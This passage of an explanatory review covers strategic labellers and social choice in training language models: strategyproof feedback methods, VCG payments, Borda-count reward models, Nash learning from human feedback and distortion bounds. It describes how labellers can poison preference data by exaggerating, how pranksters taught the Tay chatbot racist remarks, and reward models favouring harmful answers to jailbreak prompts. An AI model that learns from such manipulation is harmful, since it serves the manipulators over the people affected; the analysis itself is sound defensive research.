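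Unlike votes, demonstrations have consequences for the person who gives them. Fickinger's team studied this in a bandit apprentice game, named after the one-armed bandits in casinos. Each person pulls one of several levers, and each lever gives them a fixed reward. The AI sees which lever they pull but not the reward they get. It then pulls a lever, and everyone receives their own reward for that lever.

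Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each cook themselves one lunch while a kitchen robot watches. The robot then makes dinner for all three, choosing the dish that most of them cooked, or one of the tied dishes at random. Curry is worth 0.5 to Cleo, pasta 0.4 and soup 0.1, and she expects Ana to cook pasta and Ben soup. If Cleo cooks curry, there is a three-way tie, and the dinner is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she cooks pasta, the robot makes pasta, which is worth 0.4. If the robot had only asked, she would have said pasta. But she has to eat the lunch she cooks, so she cooks curry, because she would lose 0.1 at lunch by cooking pasta and gain only 0.07 at dinner.

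This protection is incomplete. If curry were worth 0.45 to Cleo and pasta 0.42, she would lose 0.03 by having pasta for lunch but gain 0.09. Lying can help people who only have to name a dish whenever their second choice is worth more than a third. If they have to eat the dish, lying can help only when twice the value of their second choice, minus the value of their first, is more than a third. Across all ways of dividing a total value of 1 among three dishes, this requirement reduces the share of cases in which lying can help from one third to one ninth. The follow-up gives these figures, but the earlier paper gives the reduction itself as one ninth, which doesn't match this calculation.

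People lose more by lying when they have to choose more lunches. Fickinger's team proved that voting by demonstration becomes strategyproof if each person gives more than 2C/ε demonstrations for every action the AI takes. Here C is an upper limit on what any option is worth to anyone, and each person values their favourite option more than ε above their next-best. If every dish is worth less than 0.6 and every favourite leads by more than 0.1, thirteen lunches are enough for one dinner.

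The follow-up turns this into a general condition. Each person now chooses a demonstration to maximise

β · (reward from their own work) + (reward from what the AI does).

Fickinger and colleagues call a procedure collegial if people get a large enough part of their reward through their own work. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, β > M is enough to make every procedure strategyproof, because a misleading demonstration reduces a person's reward from their own work by at least β, while the AI's actions can add at most M.

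The condition is hard to meet, because on a scale from 0 to 10, people's own work has to matter to them more than ten times as much as the AI's. In a simulated grid world with two people, the strategic one had a reason to be honest only once β passed about 100. People also have less reason to be honest the more the AI does. If a robot watches people for a week and then cooks for them for ten years, everyone has a good reason to mislead it during that week. Systems that learn first and work afterwards usually spend much less time learning than working.

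Honest demonstrations can also leave out the information the AI most needs. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the AI let people take turns and carry out each person's choice only the first time they make it. People who would rather have good things sooner then choose their options in order from best to worst, so the AI learns their full rankings, but not how strongly they prefer one option to another. In the worst case, the best possible total exceeds the expected total by a factor that grows in proportion to √(M log M), where M is now the number of options.

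### Labellers who want to steer a chatbot

Unlike Cleo, who has to eat her lunch, annotators who compare a chatbot's answers don't have to live with the result of a false label. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when annotators take advantage of this. In its model, each answer has a number of features, and an annotator's reward from an answer is the sum of those features, each multiplied by the weight the annotator puts on it. The AI estimates everyone's weights from their labels and gives the answers with the highest total reward across annotators.

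In their simplest example, Dora cares only about detail and Emil only about friendliness.

| | Detail | Friendliness | Worth to Dora | Worth to Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If both are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If Dora pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to her, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. She gains 0.25 and Emil loses 0.5.

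A labeller can also exaggerate how strongly they feel by answering more consistently than they naturally would, because the Bradley-Terry model treats consistent answers as a sign of a strong preference.

This randomness affects how Kleine Buening's team define honesty. A labeller first chooses a set of weights, true or false, and the labels then follow at random from those weights. The method is strategyproof if choosing their true weights gives every labeller the highest expected reward, whatever labels the others provide. The definition doesn't let labellers change labels that came out wrong by chance, because the researchers wanted to keep correcting noise separate from lying.

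In the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can greatly reduce the total value that labellers get from the chosen answer. Suppose 100 labellers mildly prefer answer A, which is worth about 0.01 to each of them and 0.99 in total. Answer B rhymes, which nobody cares about, but it also has a slight quality that makes it worth 0.1 to Dora. If Dora pretends to care only about rhyme, and as strongly as the method allows, B appears to be worth 0.995 to her and wins. The total falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The example depends on the other labellers being nearly indifferent. Dora couldn't outweigh them if they cared about A as strongly as the method allows.

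Strategyproofness can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening's team used Gibbard's theorem to prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total. Suppose 100 people each have a different favourite film, worth 1 to them, and all share the same second choice, worth 0.99. Every other film is worth 0 to them. Showing the second choice produces a total of 99. Random dictatorship always shows someone's favourite instead, which produces a total of 1. Procedures restricted to two films do no better unless one of the two is the shared second choice.

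To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the AI can adjust each feature independently of the others, so that more detail never has to mean less friendliness. Every feature then works like a separate scale, and a median can do for it what it did for Ana, Ben and Cleo. Their algorithm, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from their labels.
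2. Work out which other weights would also be plausible, given how few labels there are.
3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median weight on each feature.
4. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If the AI knew the reported weights exactly, this would be fully strategyproof. It would amount to a vote on each feature, in which labellers decide only whether the AI should do more of it or less. Exaggerating the strength of a preference would then achieve nothing. When the AI has to estimate the weights, errors can flip the outcome of a close vote, which leaves some room for manipulation. The most that a labeller can gain is proportional to

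κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons per labeller, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. The factor κ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the things the AI might do. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain.

The algorithm also has a limit on how far the total reward can fall below the best possible. One part of the limit shrinks as the number of labellers grows, and another shrinks as each labeller provides more comparisons. The second part is also proportional to the number of labellers, so with ten times as many labellers, each has to provide a hundred times as many comparisons to keep it constant.

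The first part shrinks only if the median weight approaches the average weight, which the proof assumes. That assumption is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around the middle. But suppose 60 percent of labellers give friendliness a weight of 0.1 and 40 percent give it −0.9. The median is 0.1 and the average is −0.3, so the AI becomes friendlier even though this lowers the total, and adding more labellers doesn't fix the problem. If a method prevents people from changing the result by exaggerating, it also prevents sincere strong feelings from counting for more.

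Wojtowicz and colleagues find a similar trade-off when they set aside the problem of estimating preferences. They show that an AI can be strategyproof if people vote separately on each choice it will face. They also find that ordinary training from human feedback amounts to a random dictatorship in the limiting case where each labeller always picks the answer they prefer and the same mix of labellers answers every kind of question. The trained model then chooses each answer as often as the labellers do. This is compatible with Dora's success because she gained by faking the strength of her feelings, which labels don't convey in the limiting case.

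*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a method that is not fully strategyproof, for groups that care only about how often the AI gives their favourite answer. Each group does best to name its true favourite, but can gain at most a limited amount by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

With no such protection, false labels can escalate. Wu and colleagues simulated two labellers whose true ideals were −0.1 and 0.3, and who could each pretend to have any ideal from −1 to 1. Each labelled 10,000 pairs of answers. Honest labels produced a model with a target of 0.103, close to the mean of their true ideals. The labeller at −0.1 then redid her labels as if her ideal were −0.536, which moved the model to −0.101, almost exactly where she wanted it. The other labeller then pretended to be at 1 and she moved to −1, which left the model at 0.024.

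The model moved by only 0.08 overall because the two exaggerations largely cancelled out. The labels were distorted more, since the final ones seem to come from two people with opposite and extreme views. The simulation makes manipulation easy by letting labellers see the result and try again. But Wu's team also proved that people who only want to push the model as far as possible in one direction should always exaggerate to the limit, even if they know nothing about the other labellers.

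### Paying for influence and for honesty

If participants can pay, a mechanism can be strategyproof and still take into account how strongly people feel. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed such a mechanism, known as VCG, in the 1960s and 1970s. Each participant pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the others.

Suppose three departments of a company share a model that can be cautious or bold. The cautious version is worth 10,000 euros more than the bold one to legal, while the bold version is worth 6,000 more to sales and 3,000 more to support. If all report honestly, the company chooses the cautious version, because 10,000 is more than 9,000, and legal pays the 9,000 in value that the other two lose. If the cautious version had been worth only 8,000 more to legal, claiming 10,000 would still have won, but legal would have paid 9,000 for something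 worth 8,000. Understating its value would either change nothing or lose legal a version worth more to it than the 9,000 it would have paid.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts VCG to this kind of shared training. The customers are groups, such as departments of one company or hospitals in one city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider trains a language model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus the usual penalty for straying from the starting model.

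Without payments, a group that gives every possible answer at least some value can gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups do, because the trained model then produces more of the answers the group prefers. Sun's team proved that with their payments, each group does best to report its preferences and size honestly. The result holds approximately when the reports contain errors. Experiments with trained language models confirmed that groups can gain by misreporting when there are no payments, and that the payments remove this incentive.

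VCG suits paying customers better than annotators, who expect to be paid. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payment schemes impractical in many real applications. Payment schemes also weight preferences by how much people will pay, so a rich hospital counts for more than a poor one with the same needs.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes that pay people for honest opinions when nobody can check the answer. In one, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted. Such schemes give a bored or careless annotator a reason to think about the question. They work less well on an annotator who wants to promote a cause, who may be happy to give up a few cents per label to influence a model that millions of people use.

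### Do real annotators and users behave like this?

None of these studies observed real annotators. Their dishonest annotators are either assumed in a proof or simulated. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states as a premise, not a finding, that annotators "are strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule". The theorems show when people would benefit from lying, but not how often they lie.

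One good objection is that a single labeller has too little influence to bother exaggerating. If 1,000 people shared the assistant instead of three, Cleo's exaggeration would move the mean by 0.001. She would also have to know how the developer combines the reports, and a professional annotator might lose their job for exaggerating. Honest labelling is probably also easiest for most annotators on most questions.

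But a person can have more influence on some questions than on others. A developer may employ thousands of annotators but only three who read Estonian or know much about a local land dispute. On questions that require such knowledge, each of the three has as much influence as Cleo had. Similarly, Dora could do so much damage because nobody else cared about the feature she chose.

People who each have little influence can still shift the result by acting as a group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people want the setting at 7, and the other 900 want 4 on average. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 4.3. If the 100 agree to report 10, it rises to 4.6, about as large a shift as Cleo achieved among three. An organisation with a cause can also explain to its members how the system works and why their labels matter, so they don't have to work it out themselves.

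Fickinger and colleagues discuss a real case of this kind: Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it a great many extreme messages. Fickinger's team argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the senders. Tay shows that a group will manipulate a learning system for fun when its members face no consequences. It is weaker evidence about paid annotators, because their employer chooses the questions and can check the answers.

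A median would have reduced the effect of extreme messages, but not the effect of sending so many. In the original example, Cleo can't move the median by reporting 10. But if she opens two more accounts and reports 9 from each, the five reports are 2, 4, 9, 9 and 9. The median is then the 9 she wants, while the mean would have risen only to 6.6. Strategyproofness protects against false reports from a fixed list of people, so somebody still has to check who is on the list.

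## How can one AI serve people whose preferences conflict?

When an AI assistant has to behave the same way towards everyone, its developer needs a rule for turning many people's preferences into one way of behaving, even if everyone reports their preferences truthfully. Economists call this rule a social welfare function if it combines everyone's utilities into a single number to maximise.

### Whose numbers count for how much?

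John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that such a rule has to be a weighted sum if it meets some fairly mild conditions. Economists call this result Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. The conditions are:

- each person's preferences over gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions;
- the preferences that the AI acts on for the group meet them too;
- whenever every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the AI.

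The AI must then rank gambles by the expected value of

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is person i's utility function and wᵢ is a fixed weight. If the AI also sides with anyone who has a preference when everybody else is indifferent, the weights can all be positive.

Two gambles that give everyone the same expected utility leave everyone indifferent, so the last condition means that the AI's preferences can depend only on people's expected utilities. The AI must also value a coin toss between two outcomes at the average of their values. A weighted sum of people's utilities is the only rule that meets both requirements.

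The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this rules out a common idea of fairness. If Ann and Ben both want the last concert ticket, an equally weighted sum gives the same value to handing it to Ann, handing it to Ben and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a chance. An AI that ranked the coin toss higher for that reason would break the independence condition.

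Someone who accepts the theorem still has to find the weights. Suppose Ann assigns a utility of 1 to option X and 0 to option Y, while Ben assigns 0 to X and 0.6 to Y. With equal weights, X wins by 1 to 0.6. Doubling Ben's numbers makes Y win by 1.2 to 1, but it doesn't change his preferences, because the units of a utility scale are arbitrary. So "equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides how to compare Ann's units of utility with Ben's.

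One way to decide is to rescale each person's values so that their favourite option is worth 1 and their least favourite 0. X and Y then tie. If we add an option Z, worth 0 to Ann and −0.6 to Ben on the original scales, Ben's rescaled values become 0.5 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z. X then wins by 1.5 to 1, although nobody wants Z. Rescaling also means treating someone who picks a restaurant for its music as if they had as much at stake as someone with a nut allergy.

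An AI that adds up people's utilities has to compare one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi thought that people can make this comparison by imagining themselves in each other's place, with each other's tastes. Some bargaining rules don't require it.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Chatbot developers rarely choose explicitly how to weight people's conflicting preferences. They pool comparisons from many annotators and resolve the conflicts by fitting one Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the model ranks answers by their Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. For a chatbot, this means ranking each answer by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, averaged over those alternatives.

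Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. Training adjusts the score r(y) of each answer y until

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z),

where z runs over the alternatives and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The left side is the share of comparisons that the model predicts y will win, and the right side is the share it really wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores put the answers in the order of their real average wins.

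This order can differ from both the majority's choice and the highest average utility. Suppose five annotators compare three answers.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Two annotators | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A has the highest average value, 0.6 against 0.18 for B and 0.08 for C, and beats each of them by three votes to two. But B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70 percent, while A averages only 60 percent. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score.

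A would win if only A and B were available, so adding C changes the result. Everyone thinks C is slightly worse than B, so C could be B with a pointless extra paragraph. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many such near-copies, and that the number of copies in the data is little evidence of what people want. They also note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The model then ranks answers by how many of these pairwise votes they win, and A comes top. So a step that looks like tidying the data can change which answer the chatbot learns to give.

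A Borda count favours answers that are acceptable to many people over answers that some love and others hate. The result may be a sensible compromise or a bland answer that few people wanted, depending on the question. A Borda count can also hurt a minority with a lot at stake. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students in the United States on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

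Suppose that 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 0.05 by reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 1. Mentioning the grant adds 0.16 to average utility, but if everyone picks the answer they prefer, the answer that mentions it loses 80 percent of comparisons. The comparisons would look the same if the low-income users gained only 0.01, although mentioning the grant would then lower average utility. Siththaranjan's team proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Bradley-Terry scores give the right order if people's disagreements are like random noise of the same kind for every answer.

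Their partial remedy is to learn a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25 percent of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13 percent and lowered accuracy on helpfulness only from 68 to 66 percent. This caution suits disagreements about harm, but it would not help in the Pell Grant case, because an answer that some people value highly and others mildly dislike also has a wide range.

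### Should developers choose the rule openly?

When AI developers collect human feedback, they decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that they should make these decisions deliberately, using social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Giving a model written principles to follow, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI, raises the same questions about who writes them. Conitzer and colleagues expect that choosing a method openly would be fairer, produce more accurate answers to factual questions and win more public acceptance. In the talk *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI* (2024), Conitzer added that doing this well would also make systems safer.

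Their paper includes an election in which the choice of rule decides everything. Twenty-three voters rank three options.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the majorities between each pair, which form a cycle here. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The method ignores the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

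Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule avoids all such problems. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule produces a consistent group ranking whatever the voters' rankings are. Suppose too that the group prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two. Then one voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always adopts. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that the last of these conditions must be dropped, which means letting other options affect whether the group ranks A above B. The example with the padded answer shows the problems this can cause.

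Voting theory may fit chatbots poorly for several reasons. An election has a short list of candidates, but a chatbot could give an almost unlimited number of answers, and each annotator sees only a few. Halpern and colleagues stress that the reward model has to generalise to new answers, new prompts and people who never labelled anything. A fair rule for combining the labels doesn't guarantee that the chatbot trained on them will treat people fairly.

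*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to making combined preferences the target of alignment, because adding up what people say they prefer may not track their welfare or produce anything they would accept as legitimate. Annotators who say which answer is less harmful are applying a norm, and a developer who counts their judgements as votes for what the annotators want has misunderstood them. This is one reason the paper prefers negotiated standards.

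These are good reasons not to settle every question by a vote, but weaker reasons to avoid social choice theory, because a developer who ignores it still ends up with a voting rule, usually something close to a Borda count. Conitzer's team also discuss letting people comment on general principles as well as single answers, which brings the two proposals closer together. But openness alone doesn't determine whether A, B or C should win the election above.

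### A game between two policies

A method that gives each answer a single score cannot represent circular majorities. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C and 80 percent prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A, which is impossible.

In the election with 23 voters, the majority preferences were circular even though every voter had a consistent ranking. Consistent rankings alone can't produce the percentages here. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so if everyone had one, the three percentages would add up to at most 200. They add up to 210, so at least a tenth of the people must have circular preferences themselves.

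The Borda counts are 0.4 for A and 0.55 for both B and C. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a chatbot trained on these scores would always give B or always give C, depending on a few stray labels. Alternatively, the chatbot could mix its answers. A policy is a set of probabilities with which an AI gives each possible answer. In a comparison of two policies, each produces an answer and a randomly chosen person picks the one she prefers. Each policy's payoff is the chance that its answer is picked. The table shows the chance that the row answer is picked over each column answer.

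| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The game is symmetric and one policy's gain is the other's loss, so in equilibrium each wins half the time. No single answer is safe, since A loses to C, B to A and C to B. The equilibrium policy therefore mixes all three, and it has to win exactly half the time against each of them. If it gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, then

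0.5a + 0.4b + 0.8c = 0.5 (against A),

0.6a + 0.5b + 0.3c = 0.5 (against B).

Because a + b + c = 1, the first equation simplifies to b = 3c and the second to a = 2c. The equilibrium policy therefore gives A one third of the time, B half the time and C one sixth of the time. It also wins half the time against C, and no rival policy can beat it on average. By contrast, a chatbot that always gives B would lose to A in 60 percent of comparisons.

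Voting theorists call this method maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers turned to the game because the usual formulas rule out circular preferences, which may well exist.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turns this game into a way of training language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. A developer can start with an existing language model, prompted to pick the better answer, and train it further on human comparisons. Because the preference model doesn't have to score each answer, it can represent circular preferences. With enough data, its prediction for A against B also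 doesn't depend on how many copies of C were in the training set.

The two policies then compete over the objective

P(π preferred to π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ),

which π tries to make large and its opponent π′ tries to make small. Here μ is the reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and τ sets the price of moving. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium.

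*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the mix with the penalty as a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey used to model people who make mistakes. If the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, 1/τ corresponds to λ, which measures how reliably a player picks the better action. With τ at 0.1, the mix is about 24 percent A, 48 percent B and 28 percent C. As τ shrinks, the mix approaches the one without a penalty.

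To find the equilibrium, the model trains against an opponent. Each writes an answer, and the preference model's verdict serves as the reward. In plain self-play, the opponent is the current version of the same model. Training can then cycle, just as the preferences do. When the model mostly answers A, C earns the highest reward. Once C becomes common, B does better, and once B becomes common, A does better again.

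The average of all the versions can still approach the equilibrium, which researchers call average-iterate convergence. But to use that average, a developer would have to store many versions of a very large model. Last-iterate convergence, where the final version itself approaches the equilibrium, is more convenient.

Munos's team do this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a blend of the current model and the reference model. They proved that after T rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ at 0.1, it takes about 80,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01. The proof covers policies written out as tables of probabilities, so it doesn't strictly apply to neural networks.

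They tried several opponents on a task in which a language model summarises texts, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model's summaries to those from the reference model and from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

| Opponent during training | Preferred to reference model | Preferred to RLHF model |
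|---|---|---|
| Current model (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Blend, 12.5% reference | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Blend, 25% reference | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Blend, 37.5% reference | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Blend, 50% reference | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Blend, 62.5% reference | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| Blend, 75% reference | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Reference model only | 94.3% | 14.8% |

A model that practises only against the fixed reference model learns to beat it but loses badly to everything else, which supports the idea of training against an opponent that improves. The comparison with RLHF is much less informative. The best of eight settings scored 59.8 percent, and three of the others clearly lost to RLHF. Munos and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair, because the two methods rely on different learned models, and that they wanted only to show that the approach works in practice. People didn't judge the summaries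 in any of these tests.

Later algorithms mostly aim for better convergence. Cai and colleagues list SPO and SPPO among those with average-iterate guarantees, and INPO and COMAL among those with last-iterate guarantees. They see the field moving from fixed opponents towards self-play. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) both measure how far a policy is from equilibrium by how well the best possible opponent could do against it. A policy can do well on this measure and still serve people badly if the preference model doesn't accurately represent their preferences.

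### How much average utility is lost?

If the goal is to maximize average utility, we can judge a method by how far it might fall short. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this with a method's distortion, which is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average, and a distortion of 2 means it might achieve only half of that.

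Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer's score is its utility to them multiplied by β. A higher β means that people choose more consistently. Using the same β for everyone settles how Ann's utility compares with Ben's, because it treats people who choose more consistently as having more at stake. People's choices then contain some information about how strongly they feel, which a simple vote would not.

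If people would prefer the worst possible answer to the best one only 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.6. Gölz's team proved that, with one comparison per person, no method can then guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) ≈ 2.34.

Their proof uses a population with a small minority. Suppose, for example, that 19 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81 percent value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always choose the special answer, while the majority choose against it only about 61 percent of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits people almost exactly in half. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but someone who sees only the comparisons can't tell which answer is special.

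Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. Its equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Under this model of how people choose, a policy can't win half its comparisons against one whose average utility is more than 2.34 times its own. This argument holds for any reference model, however the developer chose which answers to compare.

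RLHF does worse. If the model may stray as far as it likes from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the same figure, or about 5.5, and for large β it is at least about β. With a limit on straying, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. An example with made-up numbers, based on the construction by Gölz and colleagues, shows how:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
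|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C or between B and C. B wins 4.9 percent of its comparisons with C and A wins 4.4 percent, because a few people love B. The reward model therefore scores B above A, even though about 69 percent of people would choose A over B in a direct comparison. If the reference model almost never gives C and the trained model has to stay close to it, the choice is effectively between A and B. RLHF then picks B, which gives an average utility of 0.04, when A would give 0.19.

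In this example, the method neglects the majority because it tries to fit one set of scores to comparisons that no set can match. Such cases depend on people comparing answers that the finished chatbot will rarely give. Gölz's team do not establish how badly RLHF can perform when the compared answers come from the reference model.

Nash learning's guarantee depends on people being inconsistent when little is at stake. In the Pell Grant example, with β at 4.6, only about 56 percent of high-income students would choose against the information, because they lose so little by reading it. The information would then win about 55 percent of all comparisons, and Nash learning would include it. But people are often perfectly consistent about small things, as when they choose 11 euros over 10. As β grows and choices become more consistent, the guaranteed share of the possible utility shrinks towards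 zero. If the high-income students always chose the answer that suited them slightly better, Nash learning would leave the information out, just as RLHF does.

### Minorities under one policy

The two policies in the preference game are a training device, and neither represents a group of people. The low-income students can't refuse a deal or ask for something in return. Their preferences affect the outcome only through their share of the answers that the preference model learned to predict.

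If one answer beats every other by majority, the equilibrium without a penalty gives that answer every time, even if 49 percent of people would rather have another. The equilibrium was random in the A, B and C example only because the preferences formed a circle. One might want a chatbot to give each answer as often as people prefer it, 51 percent and 49 percent of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no game of this general kind can match people's preferences exactly if its payoffs depend smoothly on the original preferences. Choosing the majority's favourite needs far less precision and works for a wide range of payoffs, but the payoffs must have a form of symmetry that several preference models in current use don't guarantee.

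Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" when people disagree. More recently, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested how a good average can hide bad results for particular groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For each person in the training data, they generated one comparison from that person's ratings. They then used other people's ratings to measure how well each method served six overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. For each group, they divided the average utility it would get from the best single policy for that group by the average utility it got from the method.

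| Method | Ratio for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 |
| No training, all four coffees equally often | 1.12 |
| Brodkey and colleagues' method, policies that vary by group | 1.08 |

Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but left several groups worse off than if the system had picked coffees at random. The comparisons always followed the ratings, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case. When Brodkey's team added realistic inconsistency (β = 4), the ratio for Nash learning was still 1.27. The team chose the groups partly by looking at a separate sample of the ratings, to include some with unusual tastes, so the study shows that one policy for everyone can fail some groups but not how often it does.

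Their own method drops the assumption that everyone gets the same policy. If half of all users value only X and the other half only Y, any single policy gives people 0.5 on average, but a chatbot that can tell them apart gives everyone 1. This works only if the chatbot knows something about its users that predicts what they want, and if what it gives one person doesn't affect the others. That is realistic for coffee recommendations, but the kitchen robot still has to choose one dinner for Ana, Ben and Cleo.

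## Is it enough that each AI agent is faithful to the person it serves?

A kitchen robot that cooks for Ana, Ben and Cleo has to choose between them. Giving each of them a separate agent that wants exactly what its principal wants would not solve the problem. Faithful agents can leave all their principals worse off than they needed to be, and they can also cooperate so well that they harm other people.

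Sourbut and colleagues analyse losses to principals with what they call delegation games, in which each principal has one agent and only the agents act. A delegation game consists of two games with the same moves but separate payoffs. The agent game has the payoffs the agents act on, and the principal game has the payoffs the principals receive. If the two sets of payoffs are identical, every agent is perfectly faithful.

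### Two cars choose a road

In the paper's main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). A is worth 6 to a car and B is worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. Suppose each passenger's payoffs match their car's, so that one table describes both the cars' game and the passengers' game.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
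|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does best by taking A, whatever the other does. Its passenger gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes A, and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes B. So both cars take A and both passengers get 3, although they would average 4 if one car took B.

The passengers could toss a coin every morning to decide who takes A, and each would get 4 on average. But a faithful car that lost the toss would take A anyway, because 3 is more than 2, so the agreement works only if something makes the cars keep it.

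In the original version of the example, the cars' preferences differ from their passengers', and making each car faithful to its passenger would be enough. The first passenger prefers the scenic beachfront road, so when both cars take A, the passengers get only 2 and 3. If the first car shared its passenger's preference, it would take the beachfront, the second car would have A to itself, and the passengers would get 4 and 6. Nobody could tell which version they were in by comparing one car's preferences with its own passenger's.

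### Four sources of loss

Sourbut's team distinguishes four things that can go wrong and measures each on a scale where 1 is perfect. The last column shows the values when both cars are faithful and take A.

| Measure | What it describes | Two cars |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | 1 |
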